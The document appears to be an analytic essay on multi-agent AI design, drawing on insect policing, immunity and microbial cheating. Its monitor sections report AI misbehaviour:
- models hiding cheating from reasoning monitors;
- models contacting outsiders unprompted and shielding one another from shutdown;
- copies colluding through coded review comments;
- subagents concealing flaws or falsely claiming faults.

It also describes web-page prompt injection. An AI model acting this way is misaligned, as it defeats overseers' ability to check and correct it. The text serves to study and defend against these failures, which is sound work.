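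Replacing a subagent does not help if it was halfway through something irreversible. Suppose the migration subagent is moving 40,000 customer addresses and deletes each old record before it writes the new one. If the runtime stops it between the two steps, one customer's address is gone, and a new subagent cannot tell what it was. Such an abrupt stop is more like a cell bursting, which spills its contents and inflames the tissue around it, than like apoptosis, in which the cell packs up its contents before it disappears.

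Databases offer a partial solution called a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all get undone. With a transaction, the runtime can stop the migration at any moment without losing an address. Emails and refunds can't be undone this way, so for these many systems first send a stop order, give the program a short period to finish its current step, and then force it to stop. The runtime should set that period, because a faulty subagent may keep requesting more time.

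## Insect colonies: policing and partial conflict

A runtime can stop a faulty subagent only after something has identified the fault. An orchestrator might check five subagents closely but can't check thousands, so engineers may let the agents check one another. Similarly, a honeybee queen cannot supervise up to 50,000 workers, so the workers destroy one another's eggs, and almost none raise sons of their own.

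In one respect, insect colonies resemble groups of AI agents more than bodies do. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* concludes that the first small groups of clonal cells had no conflicts of interest, whereas insect societies had them from the start.

### Cooperation and conflict as separate measures

A superorganism is a colony so tightly integrated that biologists treat it as a single organism. According to the American Bee Journal, the Harvard entomologist William Morton Wheeler coined the term in 1928 after considering that neither a queen nor her workers can reproduce without the other.

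In *What is an organism?*, Queller and Strassmann rate groups by how much their members cooperate and how much they conflict. Organisms have a lot of cooperation and little conflict. Societies have a lot of both, simple groups have little of either, and competitors have conflict but little cooperation.

| Group | Cooperation | Conflict | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse (its cells) | Very high | Very low | Organism |
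| Honeybee colony | Very high | Low | Organism |
| Nest of *Polistes* paper wasps | High | Considerable | Society |
| Slug of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium* | High | Fairly low, higher if strains mix | Organism formed by aggregation |

These placements are rough and can change. *Contextual organismality* describes how young honeybee queens fight to the death when a colony reproduces. Once only one queen remains, the colony settles into low conflict and very high cooperation.

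Cooperation and conflict are separate measures because a group can avoid conflict without cooperating. The members of an aphid clone are genetically identical and have little to fight over, but in most species they also do little for one another. A human city has a lot of both. In *Beyond society*, Queller and Strassmann (2009) conclude that an organism's parts need not be clones, touch one another or belong to the same species. They count a mated pair of anglerfish, in which the male can fuse to the female's body, as an organism made of two unrelated individuals.

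Queller and Strassmann rate the members' behavior and treat genetic similarity as a possible explanation for it. By the same standard, we would have to observe how a group of AI agents behaves before placing it on these axes, even if the agents share weights.

### Three groups of AI agents

The online shop's five subagents are copies of one model working for one user. None of them gains when another fails, so they have little conflict, though their briefs can still give them conflicting goals. How much they cooperate depends on the set-up. Five copies that answer the same question separately, with software counting the votes, resemble the aphid clone. If they exchange results and adjust their work to one another, they are closer to an organism.

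Biologists distinguish "fraternal" groups, made of similar units that kinship holds together, from "egalitarian" groups of unlike units that depend on one another, such as a cell and its mitochondria. If a firm combines models from several vendors, the group can only be egalitarian. Suppose the firm scores its sales agent on orders taken and its refunds agent on money kept. The sales agent can raise its score by promising easy refunds that the refunds agent then refuses. This conflict makes the group more like a society than a single organism, even if both agents run on the same weights. Scoring both on what customers still own and pay for after three months would reduce the conflict.

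Agents that work for different owners usually have conflicting goals from the start. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company have to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. They all want the aid to arrive, but each government favours its own citizens and the company wants to keep costs down. This group is a society, but if two of the agents were bidding for the same contract, they would be competitors.

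Less conflict among agents isn't always good for people. Carichon and colleagues point to experiments in which competing agents divided up a market or colluded without an explicit agreement. Customers pay more when their suppliers' agents stop undercutting each other, even though the agents have moved towards the organism corner of high cooperation and low conflict.

### The arithmetic of eating eggs

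A honeybee worker cannot mate, but she has ovaries, and in bees an unfertilized egg develops into a male. A male therefore has one set of genes, all from his mother, while a female has two sets, one from each parent. How much a worker gains from rearing a particular male depends on what share of her own genes she can expect him to carry:

- Her own son carries half her genes, so the share is 0.5.
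- She got half her genes from the queen, and each of these has an even chance of being in the queen's son. The share is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- A full sister has the same single set of genes from their father and, on average, half the same genes from the queen, which makes 0.75. She passes half her genes to a son, so the share in him is 0.375.
- A half-sister has a different father. The share is 0.25 in her and 0.125 in her son.

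If the queen has mated with *n* males who father equal numbers of workers, about one worker in *n* is a full sister. The average share in other workers' sons is then

0.375/*n* + 0.125(1 − 1/*n*) = 0.125 + 0.25/*n*

| Males the queen mated with | Own son | Queen's son | Other workers' sons, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

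Honeybee queens mate with about ten males. If a worker eats another worker's egg and the colony rears a son of the queen instead, the male it rears carries, on average, 0.25 of the worker's genes rather than 0.15. If the queen had mated only once, the same act would lower that share from 0.375 to 0.25. Either way, a worker shares more genes with her own sons than with other workers' sons or the queen's, so a honeybee worker has a genetic interest both in laying eggs and in eating other workers' eggs.

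Ratnieks describes in *Male Production* how he and Kirk Visscher tested this in 1989. They used forceps to put queens' and workers' eggs into the cells of other colonies. An hour later, many of the workers' eggs were gone while the queens' eggs remained, and all 15 colonies discriminated this way. Visscher also used an inherited body colour to trace parentage and found that only about one male in a thousand was a worker's son.

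Relatedness also predicts which species will police. Ratnieks and Tom Wenseleers compared 109 species of ants, bees and wasps. Among those with behavioural data, they found worker policing in all seven species whose workers are more related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only seven of the 34 others. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of males in species whose workers are more related to the queen's sons, and 14% in species whose workers are more related to one another's sons.

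Relatedness is probably not the only reason for policing, since hornet workers police one another although their queens usually mate only once. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, argue that biologists have neglected how egg-laying by workers can harm the colony, since workers that reproduce may do less work. On either explanation, policing spreads because it benefits the genes of those that do it.

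### Enforced and voluntary altruism

In biology, altruism is behaviour that lowers an individual's own lifetime reproduction and raises another's. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, distinguish enforced altruism, which natural selection favours only because of coercion, from voluntary altruism, which selection would favour without coercion and which need not involve choice.

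They calculate how many workers would lay eggs if nobody interfered. Each additional layer replaces some of the colony's males with her own sons, but the colony loses her labour and rears fewer young. As more workers lay, each gets a smaller part of the gain and the remaining labour becomes more valuable. In large colonies, the two effects balance when the share of workers that lay is

(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

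where *r* is the workers' relatedness to one another. For honeybees, with *r* = 0.3, this is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. Even full sisters, with *r* = 0.75, would settle at 14%. Family ties alone therefore cannot explain colonies in which almost no worker lays.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared this voluntary restraint with policing in nine wasp species and the honeybee. They measured the effectiveness of policing by how much less often workers' eggs survive than queens' eggs. If 6% of workers' eggs and 90% of queens' eggs survive, policing is 1 − 0.06/0.90 = 93% effective. The table lists five of the ten species and the share that the formula predicts without policing.

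| Species | Relatedness among workers | Policing effectiveness | Workers laying, with a queen | Workers laying, without a queen | Predicted without policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% | 54% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% | 37% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% | 27% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% | 19% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% | 14% |

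Fewer workers laid eggs in species where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94 across all ten species). In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs where relatedness was higher (+0.82), the opposite of what we would expect if altruism were voluntary. Policing stops when a colony loses its queen, and in those colonies fewer workers laid eggs where relatedness was higher (−0.79), as Hamilton's rule would suggest.

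Ten species are a small sample, though the main results held after Wenseleers and Ratnieks allowed for shared ancestry. Losing a queen also removes her chemical signals, which affect workers' ovaries, so the end of policing isn't the only cause of the change in egg-laying. Still, the honeybee figures are hard to explain without enforcement. Honeybees have the lowest relatedness in the sample and the fewest laying workers, but more than a third of the workers lay once policing stops.

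Policing can also select for workers that don't lay eggs, because a worker whose eggs will almost certainly be eaten passes on more genes by working. *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) calls this restraint "acquiescence". It takes many generations to evolve and builds on cooperation that began when queens mated only once. Howe and colleagues point out that single mating made a worker as related to her siblings, on average, as to her own young.

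Preventing selfishness is less wasteful than punishing it. Honeybee workers control how much food each larva gets, so only about one female in 10,000 becomes a queen. In *Melipona* stingless bees, future queens and workers grow in identical sealed cells, so adult workers cannot control their development. Up to 20% of the females become queens, far more than the colony can use, and the workers kill the surplus. Removing a subagent's permission to edit a file is like controlling the food, while having another agent find and undo its edits is more like killing surplus queens.

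### Giving an AI monitor a reason to report

A honeybee worker has a genetic interest in removing other workers' eggs. An AI monitor has no comparable incentive to report a fault unless its training or instructions make reporting part of its goal, and a badly chosen reward can even discourage reporting.

Suppose developers train the shop's security subagent with a reward for finishing on time. Reporting a flaw delays the job and loses the subagent 2 points. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the owner later finds the flaw and the subagent loses 5 points. Silence therefore loses 0.2 × 5 = 1 point on average, so training will favour it. Reporting becomes the better choice if the owner finds more than 40% of unreported flaws, or if each confirmed report earns more than 1 point. But a subagent rewarded for reporting flaws also gains when another subagent produces them, and the two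 could score well together if one plants flaws and the other reports them.

Agents with different owners may already have a reason to punish cheating. Ratnieks and Wenseleers give the example of cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes bite off mucus instead. The larger fish may chase the cheat, switch to another cleaner, or avoid a cleaner it has seen cheating. Cleaners cooperate more after being chased, so punishment can benefit the punisher even when the animals are unrelated. A purchasing agent could similarly stop dealing with a supplier's agent that misstates its stock. This won't work if the supplier can start a new instance of its agent under another name.

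Insect workers also evade or resist policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen that polices them. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other bees fail to remove, possibly because the eggs carry the chemical marks of a queen's egg. An AI monitor similarly relies on indirect evidence, such as the wording of a report or an agent's written reasoning, and an agent can learn to make that evidence look good.

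Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that AI monitors are useful but can be fooled. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning can catch cheating that is hard to see in the result, even if the monitor is the weaker model. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model trained against such a monitor could keep cheating while leaving its intentions out of its reasoning. In other tests, models that found apparent evidence of fraud contacted outsiders without being told to, which could do harm if a model had misread the evidence. Potter and colleagues also found that models sometimes shield one another from shutdown. Most of these situations were staged, so they are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they do it.

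A monitor with the same weights as the agent it monitors is likely to miss the same problems, and the two may also collude more easily. For example, a coding subagent might leave a comment that looks ordinary to a person but that its copy, acting as reviewer, takes as a request to approve the change. The owner could hide comments and authorship from the reviewer, or use a different model for the review.

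The owner can also test a monitor much as Ratnieks and Visscher tested bees, by mixing deliberately flawed changes with sound ones and counting how many of each the monitor passes. The formula for policing effectiveness is useful here because a monitor can't raise its score by rejecting changes indiscriminately. A monitor that passes 5% of the flawed changes and 5% of the sound ones rejects 95% of the flawed changes but scores 1 − 0.05/0.05 = 0.

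### Immune surveillance and overreaction

The body also polices its own cells. Amdam and Seehuus compare the surveillance that keeps order in a honeybee colony with the surveillance that fails in cancer. The T cells that kill infected cells can also attack a tumour cell if the protein fragments on its surface look abnormal. Mice without working T and B cells develop more tumours than normal mice. People who take immune-suppressing drugs after an organ transplant have higher rates of several cancers, especially those that viruses cause. The increase is much smaller for some other common cancers, so immune surveillance seems to be only one of the body's defences.

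Some tumour cells escape by no longer displaying fragments. Natural killer cells, another part of the immune system, catch some of these cells by attacking any that display too few. An engineer can copy that rule by having the runtime suspend any agent that stops writing its log, whatever the reason. Other tumour cells carry a protein called PD-L1, which switches off T cells that attach to it. Drugs that block PD-L1 or its receptor allow T cells to shrink the tumour in some patients.

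The same drugs can cause T cells to attack healthy tissue in the gut, skin, lungs or thyroid. In rare cases they inflame the heart, which can be fatal. Autoimmune diseases cause similar damage without any drug. In type 1 diabetes, for example, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. To limit such attacks, the body kills many developing T cells that react strongly to its own proteins before they can enter circulation. It also maintains regulatory T cells, which restrain the others.

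Mutual policing among AI agents could overreact in a similar way. Suppose 100 healthy agents each review the other 99, and each review has a 1% chance of a false accusation. If one accusation is enough to stop an agent, each agent has a 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%, chance of getting through a round, so the group would stop 63 of its healthy members on average. If stopping an agent takes five accusations, the chance of stopping a healthy one falls to about 0.3%. Honeybees can let a single worker destroy an egg because the queen can easily replace it, as she can lay more than a thousand a day.

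The five-accusation rule works this well only if the reviewers make independent mistakes. T cells' mistakes are nearly independent, even though the cells all start with the same genome, because each cell assembles its receptor from randomly chosen gene segments. Copies of a model have no such random step, so a healthy agent could collect 50 accusations as easily as five.

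## Competent parts and control of the whole

Policing deals with agents that have already misbehaved, but engineers also have to decide in advance how much each agent may work out for itself. An orchestrator that dictates every step leaves its subagents unable to respond to problems its instructions don't cover, while subagents that choose their own steps may choose some that the owner would have forbidden. Levin and Bennett use biology to argue for giving parts more freedom. Other researchers use the same biology to argue for limiting what each part can do.

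### Setting a target and leaving the route open

Levin calls the body a multiscale competency architecture, a system whose parts, and the parts of those parts, each solve problems at their own level. A higher level sets a target, and the level below finds a way to reach it. *Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) gives an example from frog embryos, where a certain pattern of cell voltages marks where an eye will form. Researchers reproduced that pattern elsewhere in the embryo by altering ion channels, and eyes grew there, some from gut cells, without the researchers having to direct the construction. When the altered cells were too few to make a lens, they recruited unaltered neighbours, and together they built one of normal size.

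The controller of such a system can leave out most of the detail, because cells that receive a signal meaning "build an eye here" can handle the rest. The system can also repair itself, because its parts keep working towards the target even when some are missing or start in the wrong place. In the online shop, the orchestrator could tell the migration subagent that every old address must survive the change and that the checkout page must be able to read it. A subagent with that target can deal with an address that has no postcode, which might cause a fixed list of commands to fail.

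### Bennett's case for delegation

Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, turns this idea into a mathematical argument, most recently in a version of February 2026. By intelligence he means efficient adaptation, which needs few examples and little energy. He describes systems along three dimensions:

- **Abstraction** is the way one layer rests on another. An AI model runs on a software library, which runs on other software, which runs on a chip.
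- **Distribution** is the way work is spread within a layer, for example over fifty computers.
- **Delegation** is how far down the layers the power to adapt extends.

A system can distribute work without delegating any control. A company may run one model on thousands of chips, and no chip can change what it does. Bennett illustrates the difference with food stamps and a basic income. Both can give people the same amount, but only the basic income lets them decide what to buy. He argues that today's AI systems adapt mostly in their upper software layers, while the layers beneath stay fixed. A body's cells and organs adapt too.

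Bennett offers informal reasons to expect delegation to help. A drone swarm fails if the one drone planning all its movements is damaged, whereas drones that negotiate with their neighbours can carry on. Armies that practise "mission command" tell units what a commander wants to achieve and let them depart from detailed orders, so they can act sooner after noticing a problem. He describes these as thought experiments that build intuition and relies on a theorem for the formal claim.

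### Weakness and the Law of the Stack

The theorem depends on a quantity Bennett calls weakness. In his model, a policy is a set of commitments, and its weakness is the number of ways to add commitments without contradiction, counting the option of adding none. Suppose the shop's database can meet any combination of three conditions: every address has a postcode, every address belongs to one customer, and every customer has a default address. A policy that requires only postcodes can stay as it is, add either of the other conditions, or add both, so its weakness is 4. A policy that requires postcodes and single ownership has a weakness of 2.

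Weak policies are therefore flexible. Bennett argues that when several policies fit past experience equally well, the weakest is the most likely to keep working in new situations. He reports that in earlier experiments, a system that preferred weak policies performed 110 to 500% better than one that preferred simple policies.

Bennett then considers two neighbouring layers. Let *W* be the weakness of the policy in the lower layer, and *V* the greatest weakness of any correct policy in the layer above. What he calls the Law of the Stack amounts to

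*V* ≤ 2<sup>*W*</sup>

He states it in terms of the upper layer's "utility", which is *V* minus the number of outputs that count as correct for the task. The law assumes that each layer has a finite vocabulary of conditions, that the upper layer's vocabulary comes entirely from what the lower policy leaves open, and that the upper layer has at least one correct policy. The proof takes three steps:

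1. The lower policy has *W* possible completions, and each supplies at most one term to the upper layer's vocabulary. The upper layer therefore has at most *W* terms.
2. A statement in the upper layer is a selection of those terms. Each term is either in or out, so there are at most 2<sup>*W*</sup> statements.
3. Every completion of an upper policy is one of those statements, so no upper policy can have more than 2<sup>*W*</sup> completions.

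If the database policy requires only postcodes, *W* is 4 and the ceiling for the layer above is 16. If the policy also requires single ownership, *W* falls to 2 and the ceiling to 4. Strict rules in a lower layer can limit the flexibility of the layer above, however capable that layer is.

Bennett's proof is sound, but his conclusion that any gain in utility above requires a weaker policy below follows only for a system already at its ceiling. If the best upper policy has a weakness of 5 and the ceiling is 16, a different lower policy, as weak as the current one, might allow a better upper policy. Weakness also counts statements that mean the same thing separately. In the database example, the 16 statements describe only five different sets of situations, because combining "postcodes" with "postcodes and single ownership" adds nothing to the second term alone.

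The law also concerns layers in which the upper is built out of the lower, as software is built out of operations on a chip. An orchestrator is not built out of its subagents, so to apply the law to the shop, we would have to treat the whole team's behaviour as the upper layer and the subagents' behaviour as the lower one. Bennett's model of cancer fits a team more directly because it concerns parts in the same layer.

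### How one prohibition can split a group

In this model, each part has a set of policies that work for it, and the group can act as one only if some policy is in every set. Suppose there are five layouts for the shop's addresses. The migration subagent (A) can build layouts 1, 2 and 3, the checkout subagent (B) can use 2, 3 and 4, and the test subagent (C) can check 3, 4 and 5. Only layout 3 works for all of them. The owner then forbids A to build layout 3, without telling B or C.

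| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| A, migration | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2} |
| B, checkout | {2, 3, 4} | {2, 3, 4} |
| C, test | {3, 4, 5} | {3, 4, 5} |
| Shared by A and B | {2, 3} | {2} |
| Shared by B and C | {3, 4} | {3, 4} |
| Shared by A and C | {3} | None |
| Shared by all | {3} | None |

Each subagent can still work, but no layout suits all three. Bennett calls such a system over-constrained, and any set of parts that still has a policy in common a "splinter". A and B could proceed with layout 2, which C cannot check. B and C could agree on layout 3 or 4, which A cannot or may not build. Bennett proves that whatever an over-constrained system does, it leaves out at least one part, because a policy that worked for every part would be in the shared set, which is empty.

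Bennett sees this as a formal counterpart of Levin's account of cancer, in which cells lose the body's shared goal and pursue their own. He concludes that too much control from above can cause the failure it was meant to prevent. The example supports him, because the owner made cooperation impossible for all three subagents by banning one option for one of them. But the number of bans is a poor guide to the damage, since banning layout 1 would not have harmed the group.

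The owner may have a good reason for the ban, for example if layout 3 would show customers' addresses to strangers. The group can then recover without lifting the ban if another subagent gains an option. If C learns to check layout 2, all three subagents share that layout. Bennett advises removing every constraint that the system's purpose does not strictly require, but he acknowledges that what is strictly required depends on the designer's goals and values.

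The result shows only whether a shared policy is possible. The parts may not find it, and the sets don't indicate whether it is good for people. If layout 3 exposes addresses, the whole group agreed on a harmful plan before the ban, and it was right to break that agreement. The model also leaves out the competition among cells that makes a tumour grow. An over-constrained team of subagents might simply stop and report that it cannot finish.

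### The case for tighter limits

The main argument against delegation starts from the same freedom that Bennett values:

1. A part that finds its own route can consider routes that its principal never thought of.
2. The principal's stated target seldom rules out every route that the principal would reject.
3. A more capable part searches more routes, so it is more likely to find one of these, and it may prefer it if it is quicker.
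4. The principal has no agreed list of steps to compare with what the part does, so a bad route is harder to predict and to detect.

Premise 2 matters most, because if the target were complete, every successful route would be acceptable. The shop's target was for every old address to survive and be readable, so a subagent could meet it by copying all the addresses to a public web page. A policy that leaves ten independent yes-or-no choices open has a weakness of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. Bennett sees this as flexibility, but someone who has to verify the subagent in advance has 1,024 cases to check.

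Competent parts are also easy to redirect. Levin describes how signals from fungi or insect embryos make a plant's leaf cells build galls, elaborate growths quite unlike a normal leaf. The parasite needs only the right signal because the cells can already build complex structures. A subagent that can carry out a large task from a one-line brief can also carry out a one-line instruction that an attacker hides in a file.

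In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building systems from agents that are deliberately limited in what they can observe, infer, do and try to achieve. They too cite multicellular organisms as evidence that a collective can do what none of its parts can. Each agent would have a kind of contract that lists the inputs it may receive, the tools and data it may use, and the records it must keep. An inspector could check one agent against its contract more easily than they could check a large model against everything it might do.

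The limits can also separate abilities that are dangerous in combination. Hyland and colleagues give the example of an office assistant that can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders. A malicious web page could contain instructions to send the data to an outsider, and the assistant could follow them. If the agent that reads the web has no access to the data, and the agent with the data cannot contact outsiders, the same page does much less harm. Similarly, one agent can propose a change and another can approve it.

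Hyland and colleagues accept that their design gives less general ability for the same amount of computing. They also accept that limited agents can interact in unexpected ways, that some research and planning needs a generalist, and that useful abilities cannot always be separated from harmful ones. An orchestrator with unlimited access would be the single powerful agent they want to avoid, so they would limit its authority too, or have several orchestrators check one another.

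### How advocates of delegation can reply

To control a task in detail, a controller must know what is going on, and the agent closest to a problem often finds out first. *DynaHMRC* (2026), a study of robot teams controlled by language models, describes a central planner that misjudged how far a task had progressed. Every robot stood idle, and the team was slow to recover a missing object. With local control, one robot's mistake about progress would not automatically have stopped the others.

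Advocates can also answer the worry about prediction, because an observer may be able to predict a result without predicting the steps. Nobody can predict the path of each cell as an axolotl regrows a leg, but biologists can predict that the leg will grow back because they have watched many axolotls. Levin points out that if researchers mix frog and axolotl cells in one embryo, nobody can tell from the two genomes whether the embryo will have legs. A new team of agents is more like the mixed embryo, at least until engineers have watched it do many similar jobs.

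For mixed systems of living and engineered parts, Bennett recommends that the designer set some constraints, observe what the system does, tighten or relax the constraints, and repeat. This is sensible when the migration subagent works on a test copy of the database, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but on the live database the first mistake might delete customers' addresses before the designer can tighten the constraints.

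Bennett could agree with Hyland and colleagues on many limits, because Bennett accepts constraints that the system's purpose requires, and that purpose can include protecting customers' privacy. They differ over what to do when nobody knows whether a limit is necessary. Bennett's rule favours removing it, while Hyland and colleagues want people to grant general abilities deliberately and cautiously. Bennett's default makes more sense where rigid behaviour is the main danger and mistakes are reversible, but the opposite default makes more sense where one unforeseen action could do lasting harm.

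### Experiments on autonomy and central coordination

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of organizing teams of language models on invented business tasks, such as planning a change of security systems. In a pilot with eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini, another language model scored the solutions on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the roles | What an agent learns about the others | Score |
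|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordinator | The coordinator | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
| Fixed order | Each agent, in turn | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Announced intentions | Each agent | What the others intend to do | 0.510 |
| Full autonomy | Each agent, all at once | Roles from previous tasks | 0.503 |

The fixed order scored 44% higher than full autonomy. In a larger test with 16 agents, it beat the central coordinator by 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Dochkina concludes that teams do best with a little imposed structure when agents are free to choose their own roles.

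The arrangements differ in what agents could see as well as in their autonomy, though, and this difference in information may explain more of the result. Agents chose their own roles in three of the four arrangements, and the two in which they could not see finished work scored well below the central coordinator. GLM-5's results also suggest that information matters more. In a separate test, it scored 9.6% lower when its agents chose their roles than when the roles were fixed, yet it still gained from the fixed order. Claude scored 3.5% higher with free roles, so more capable models may make better use of freedom. Language models judged all the solutions, and these judges can be biased, for example towards long answers.

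In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), Peng, Lin and colleagues varied delegation more finely. At one extreme, a central controller planned the task, picked agents and reviewed their work. At the other, each agent decided whether to do a piece of work, split it or pass it on. In between, a coordinator divided the task into larger or smaller pieces and sent a varying share of them to the decentralized team. The model and the five agents stayed the same across all 15 settings. In five of six tests, at least one intermediate setting was more accurate than both extremes, but no setting was best in every test.

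That result is weaker evidence for intermediate settings than it sounds, because 13 of the 15 settings tested were intermediate. If all 15 were equally good and differed only by chance, an intermediate setting would do best in about 5.2 of six tests on average. There is stronger evidence that the best setting depended on the task.

Kim and colleagues found the same when they gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets. The table shows how three kinds of team scored relative to a single agent on five of the six tasks.

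| Task | No communication | Agents message one another | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Workplace tasks | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Planning game | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

Teams without communication did worst on all five of these tasks, while central coordination did better than direct messaging on two of them and worse on three. But on the sixth task, which involved jobs at a computer's command line, teams without communication scored 1.7% higher than a single agent, and centrally coordinated teams scored 19.2% lower. The software and command-line tests used only 20 problems for each combination of model and team, so small differences on them may be due to chance.

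Tests with robots have also had mixed results. *DynaHMRC* reports that its decentralized teams completed tasks more reliably than a centrally planned system. *Tool-RoCo* (2025) tested whether models could decide for themselves when to call on other robots, and concluded that they did not organize themselves well enough to cooperate. Even GPT-5 had difficulty, though newer models may do better.

### How errors spread

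Kim and colleagues' figures for the growth of errors, 17.2 without communication and 4.4 with a central coordinator, are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, relative to 1 for a single agent. They made these estimates from records of each run. The figure was 7.8 for agents that messaged one another and 5.1 for a coordinator combined with such messages. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of a single agent. The extra-work figure was no longer a statistically significant predictor of performance once the researchers accounted for other features of coordination, such as efficiency.

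*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of why a coordinator might help. Each of *n* agents gets its piece wrong with probability *p*, a central checker catches a share *d* of the errors, and the result fails if any error gets through. If the errors are independent, the chance of failure is

1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *d*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

If five subagents each fail independently 5% of the time, the chance that at least one error gets through is 22.6% without a checker and 6.1% with a checker that catches three in four errors. Kim and colleagues' figures cannot be used in this formula because they are averages over very different tasks.

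The benefit in this model comes entirely from checking. An orchestrator can inspect the finished database without having dictated how the migration subagent built it, so an owner can centralize checking and still let subagents choose their methods. Other drawbacks depend on who assigns the work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) predicts that decentralized teams will exchange more messages and overwrite one another's files more often, and that a slow member will delay a centralized team more.

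All these experiments mainly measure how well a team did its task, so a team can score highly using methods its principal would reject. Dochkina includes compliance failures in an overall score but gives no separate rate for them. A direct test would offer agents a forbidden shortcut, vary how freely they could choose their steps, and count how often they took the shortcut.

### Means, goals, resources and duration

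"Autonomy" covers several permissions that an owner can grant separately. The table gives possible wide and narrow versions of each for the migration subagent.

| | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Means | It chooses the database layout and the order of steps | It runs commands that the orchestrator wrote |
| Goals | It decides that the shop also needs a loyalty scheme, and builds one | It moves the addresses and can only suggest other work |
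| Resources | It can use the live database and the company's cloud account | It has a test copy and $20 |
| Duration | It runs until it decides that it has finished | It stops after two hours unless the owner renews its permission |

Most of the evidence for delegation is about letting parts choose how to reach a goal they were given. The researchers' signal caused the frog cells to build an eye, but the cells found their own way to build it. In Bennett's model, the task fixes which outputs are correct, and weakness measures the freedom that remains. Dochkina's teams chose their own roles, but their tasks were assigned. None of this supports letting a subagent choose its own goals, which Softmax's organic alignment would partly require. Dochkina proposes that only people should set an organization's mission and values, but that the system may suggest standards for people to approve and may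 manage the details of coordination itself.

Giving a subagent wide freedom to choose how it works can be safer if its resources and time are tightly limited. A subagent that may try any layout, but only on a test copy and for two hours, can do little lasting damage. The owner has to limit the resources that the particular agent depends on. Hyland and colleagues compare two chess programs, one that looks up positions in a table of past games and one that calculates ahead. Less thinking time would weaken the second program but hardly affect the first, whereas a smaller memory would limit the first.

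Any limit on a subagent can also rule out the last option that all the subagents share. If layout 3 takes three hours to build, a two-hour limit on the migration subagent rules out that layout, even though the owner never mentioned layouts. The orchestrator can check for this before work starts by asking each subagent which options it could carry out within its limits and comparing the lists. If no option appears on every list, the owner can decide which limit to relax, or which subagent needs another ability, before two of the subagents go ahead without the third.

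## Defection, miscoordination and collective misdirection in language-model systems

A team of subagents can fail because one takes advantage of the others, because they misunderstand one another, or because they work well together on something their principal never asked for. The owner of the online shop might see the same broken checkout page in all three cases, but each case needs a different fix. Biologists have long had to distinguish cheats from organisms that are merely bad at cooperating, so their definition of cheating is a useful starting point.

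### From cheating microbes to defecting agents

Melanie Ghoul, Ashleigh Griffin and Stuart West proposed in 2014 that a trait counts as cheating if it benefits the cheat and harms a cooperator, and if both effects arise because the cooperator's help goes to the cheat instead of the recipient it evolved to benefit. They measure both effects by inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's own offspring and its effect on its relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Because the definition requires diverted help, it excludes ordinary competition, such as a bacterium outgrowing its neighbours by digesting sugar faster. A bacterium does cheat if it uses the iron-gathering molecules its neighbours secrete without making any itself.

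*Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* separates defection, exploitation and cheating in a way that biologists can measure. It studies *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose cells gather when they starve, and some then become spores. Suppose normal cells make 100 spores when grown without other strains, and the same number of mutant cells makes only 20. The mutant is a defector because it contributes too little to do well without partners. Suppose that when the two are mixed, the mutant makes 60 spores and the normal cells make 90. The mutant is exploiting the normal cells, because it does better with them than alone, but it isn't cheating, because they still make more spores. It would be cheating if it made more than they did, such as 110 spores to their 70.

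Cheats can also manipulate how others behave, as well as holding back their own contribution. *The evolution of manipulative cheating* uses a mathematical model to show that selection can favour this manipulation, and that this can start an arms race between manipulation and its suppression. A subagent that exaggerates an emergency so that its teammates drop their own work would be doing something similar.

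A subagent has no offspring, so applying the definition to it requires a substitute for fitness. The table gives four candidates.

| Substitute for fitness | Where it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of later agents with the same instructions or memory | Agents that people copy and select | Says nothing about a subagent that people use once |
| Reward during training | Explaining where a habit came from | Usually absent once the agent is at work |
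| Score on the agent's own brief | Checking one job | Depends on how well someone wrote the brief |
| What the agent gives up to get something | Agents with fairly stable preferences | Can change with the wording of the choice |

For a single job, the most practical measure of what an agent gains is its score on the brief, because the owner can observe it. An agent then defects if it raises its own score by diverting help teammates gave for another purpose, and the team does worse as a result. Suppose each of the shop's subagents may run 20 tests and can lend unused runs to a teammate that is stuck. The checkout subagent defects if it claims a fault it doesn't have and takes the migration subagent's runs, so that it finishes sooner but the migration goes untested. As with cheating cells, a subagent doesn't have to want anything to meet this definition.

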